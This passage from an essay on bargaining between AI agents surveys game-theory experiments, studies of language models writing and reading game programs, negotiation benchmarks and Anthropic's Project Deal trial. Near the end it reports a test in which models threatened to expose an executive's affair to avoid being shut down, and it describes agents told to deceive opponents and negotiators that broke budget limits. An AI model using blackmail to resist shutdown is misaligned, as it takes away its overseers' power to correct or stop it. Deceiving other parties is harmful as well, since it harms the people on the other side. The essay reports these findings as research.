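Choosing the rule seems to have affected how hard the poorest students worked. In groups that had chosen their rule, students who received more than they paid in tax corrected an average of 3.66 mistakes in the first round and 5.42 in the last. Under an imposed rule, the average fell from 3.20 to 3.05. Frohlich and Oppenheimer calculated that a gap as large as the one in the last round would arise by chance about 1 time in 500. Their test treats each student as independent, but students in the same group had talked to one another, so the result is less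 certain than that figure suggests.

These results don't show that A would tolerate a floor. The imposed floor of $9,900 a year was worth about $1.19 per round on the experiment's pay scale. The other students together never had to give any one student more than that, while a student who corrected ten mistakes earned $13. The experimenters also collected the tax before paying anyone. The students stayed loyal to a rule that cost the best workers fairly little and that nobody could evade. In the running example, a floor of 0.25 would require A to give up a quarter of everything, and A could fight instead.

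### Refusing unfair offers

Yudkowsky devised his rule of random refusal for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the second player refuses. People often turn down small offers, although a purely selfish second player would accept any positive amount.

A 2004 review of 37 papers by Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen found that first players offered 40% on average and second players refused 16% of offers. In many experiments, second players refuse about half of offers below 20%, which is often enough to make greedy offers earn less than an equal split. A player who offers $2 out of $10 and is refused half the time earns $4 on average, compared with about $5 from offering an equal split.

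The same refusal rate would be enough for B. If A demanded everything that peace saves and B refused half the time, A would do no better on average than if it had offered to split the saving equally.

But B may not be willing to refuse. People often turn down unfair offers out of anger, but they seem less willing to do so when a lot of money is at stake. In 2011, Steffen Andersen and colleagues reported that in poor villages in north-east India, people almost stopped refusing low offers when the sums were very large. Refusals also depend on custom. Joseph Henrich reported in 2000 that the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered 26% of the money on average and almost never refused an offer. An AI that wants only thumbtacks would have neither the anger nor the custom, so it would have to commit itself to refusing in a way that A could check.

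A merger also takes away the power to refuse. Economists study a similar situation in the dictator game, in which the second player must accept whatever the first player gives. In a 2011 review of these experiments, Christoph Engel found that first players gave about 28% on average, but more than a third gave nothing. Those who gave did so for their own reasons, and B's share after a merger would likewise depend on the merged agent's objective.

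### Programs written by language models

Language models can read and write code, so researchers can test program games with them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first checked whether models could predict a program's behavior from its code alone. They used 239 programs that people had written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and asked each model whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

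The researchers removed comments and disguised the programs' names so that models couldn't rely on them. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the twelve models, was then right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced nearly every name in the code with a random string. Programs that acted partly at random were harder to predict.

Newer models can probably do better, but B would face a harder problem than the one in the test. The test covers only how a program treats an opponent that never defects, and nobody wrote the programs to deceive the models. B would need to know how A's program would treat B's program, and A might have hidden a trap in the code.

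In a second experiment, agents that ran on the language model Kimi K2 played against each other. Each match had ten stages. At every stage after the first, each agent could read the program its opponent had used in the previous stage before writing a new one. The two new programs then read each other's code and played ten rounds. The researchers gave the agents one of three instructions:

- get the highest possible score;
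- get the highest possible score without deceiving or exploiting the opponent;
- get the highest possible score, using deception where it helps.

The agents played the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which they collected coins on a grid. In the coin game, a player gains one point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two if its opponent takes that coin. The researchers ran ten matches for each pairing.

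The honest agents lost a moderate number of points to the other two types. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which types would spread if successful agents became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the coin game, agents that only pursued the highest score replaced both the honest and the deceptive agents.

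Even in the prisoner's dilemma, the honest agents' success seems to have depended more on repetition than on readable code. Programs examined their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The agents learned to respond to their opponent's past behaviour, and many settled on versions of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player that defects against a cooperator gets 5 points instead of 3. If both then defect in the next round, each gets 1 point instead of 3, so a single round of retaliation cancels the gain.

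A value handshake has no later rounds in which B could retaliate. The experiment also gave both agents the same payoffs, so neither was in B's position, and it didn't let either agent act outside the program it had submitted. A closer test would be a single game between unequal agents in which one could win a large prize by ignoring its own program.

### When one negotiator is stronger

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied bargaining between unequal models. Nine models took turns as buyers and sellers of 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Each seller knew an estimate of the product's wholesale cost, and each buyer had one of five budgets. Each pair could bargain for up to 30 rounds.

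To measure how much money a weaker agent loses for its user, the researchers first had DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, act as both buyer and seller. They then replaced it on one side with GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models. Buyers with a weaker model paid about 1% to 2% more, and sellers with a weaker model received about 7% to 14% less. The comparison uses only 39 cases in which every pair of models reached a deal. The average price was more than $1.4 million when DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, so the most expensive products largely determine these percentages.

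The weaker side's one real protection was that it could walk away. A seller who never accepts less than cost can't lose money on a sale, however clever the buyer is. But the models didn't always use this protection. The smaller Qwen model exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in about 8% as a seller. GPT-3.5 broke each limit in about 6% of cases. Most of the stronger models broke the limits less often, but none always kept to them. The limits were only instructions to the model, and no separate program blocked deals that violated them.

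Some buyers also revealed their budgets when sellers asked, despite instructions to keep them private unless disclosure was necessary. The sellers then based their offers on those budgets, and some buyers agreed to pay more than the listed retail price. B's delegate could make the same mistake by revealing how little B would accept to avoid a war.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a field trial with newer models at the company's San Francisco office. For a week in December 2025, AI agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each of whom had a $100 budget. The agents negotiated without consulting the people they represented. Anthropic ran the market four times but carried out the trades from only one run, in which everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5. That run produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

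In two of the other runs, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Across the four runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large, since the median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once the researchers controlled for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

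The employees with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 was fair to both sides, their deals scored 4.06, compared with 4.05 for deals made by Opus. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. B's power to refuse bad terms wouldn't help if B couldn't tell that they were bad.

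This was a small trial among volunteers who worked together, and Anthropic was testing its own models. An agent that disliked an offer could also look for another buyer or seller, but B can bargain only with A, and A can start a war if the talks fail.

### Threats and early commitments

Neither market tested extortion. Anthropic had published a closer test in June 2025, in which models managed email for a fictional company. A model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of trials. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid shutdown, so the figure doesn't show how often models would make threats in ordinary use. But the executive's only protection in this test was the model's restraint, and it seldom protected him. The test also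 did not examine how a model would respond to a threat from another AI.

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models make commitments that would prevent a safe Pareto improvement later. A model might, for example, support locking in a high demand without considering that its rival could do the same. The Center also plans to test whether models think of such improvements when relevant and reason about them clearly. The researchers' informal impression is that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even when given a lot of background information.

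The tests will look for clear mistakes, not how hard a model bargains in general. Training a model to bargain differently could backfire, for example by making it delay commitments that would have helped both sides. The researchers expect that clear mistakes may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases, and they are unsure how much they can learn about future models from today's. They hope to share their findings with safety teams at AI companies.

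A model could pass all these tests and still offer B very little, since none of them measures how it would divide the resource.
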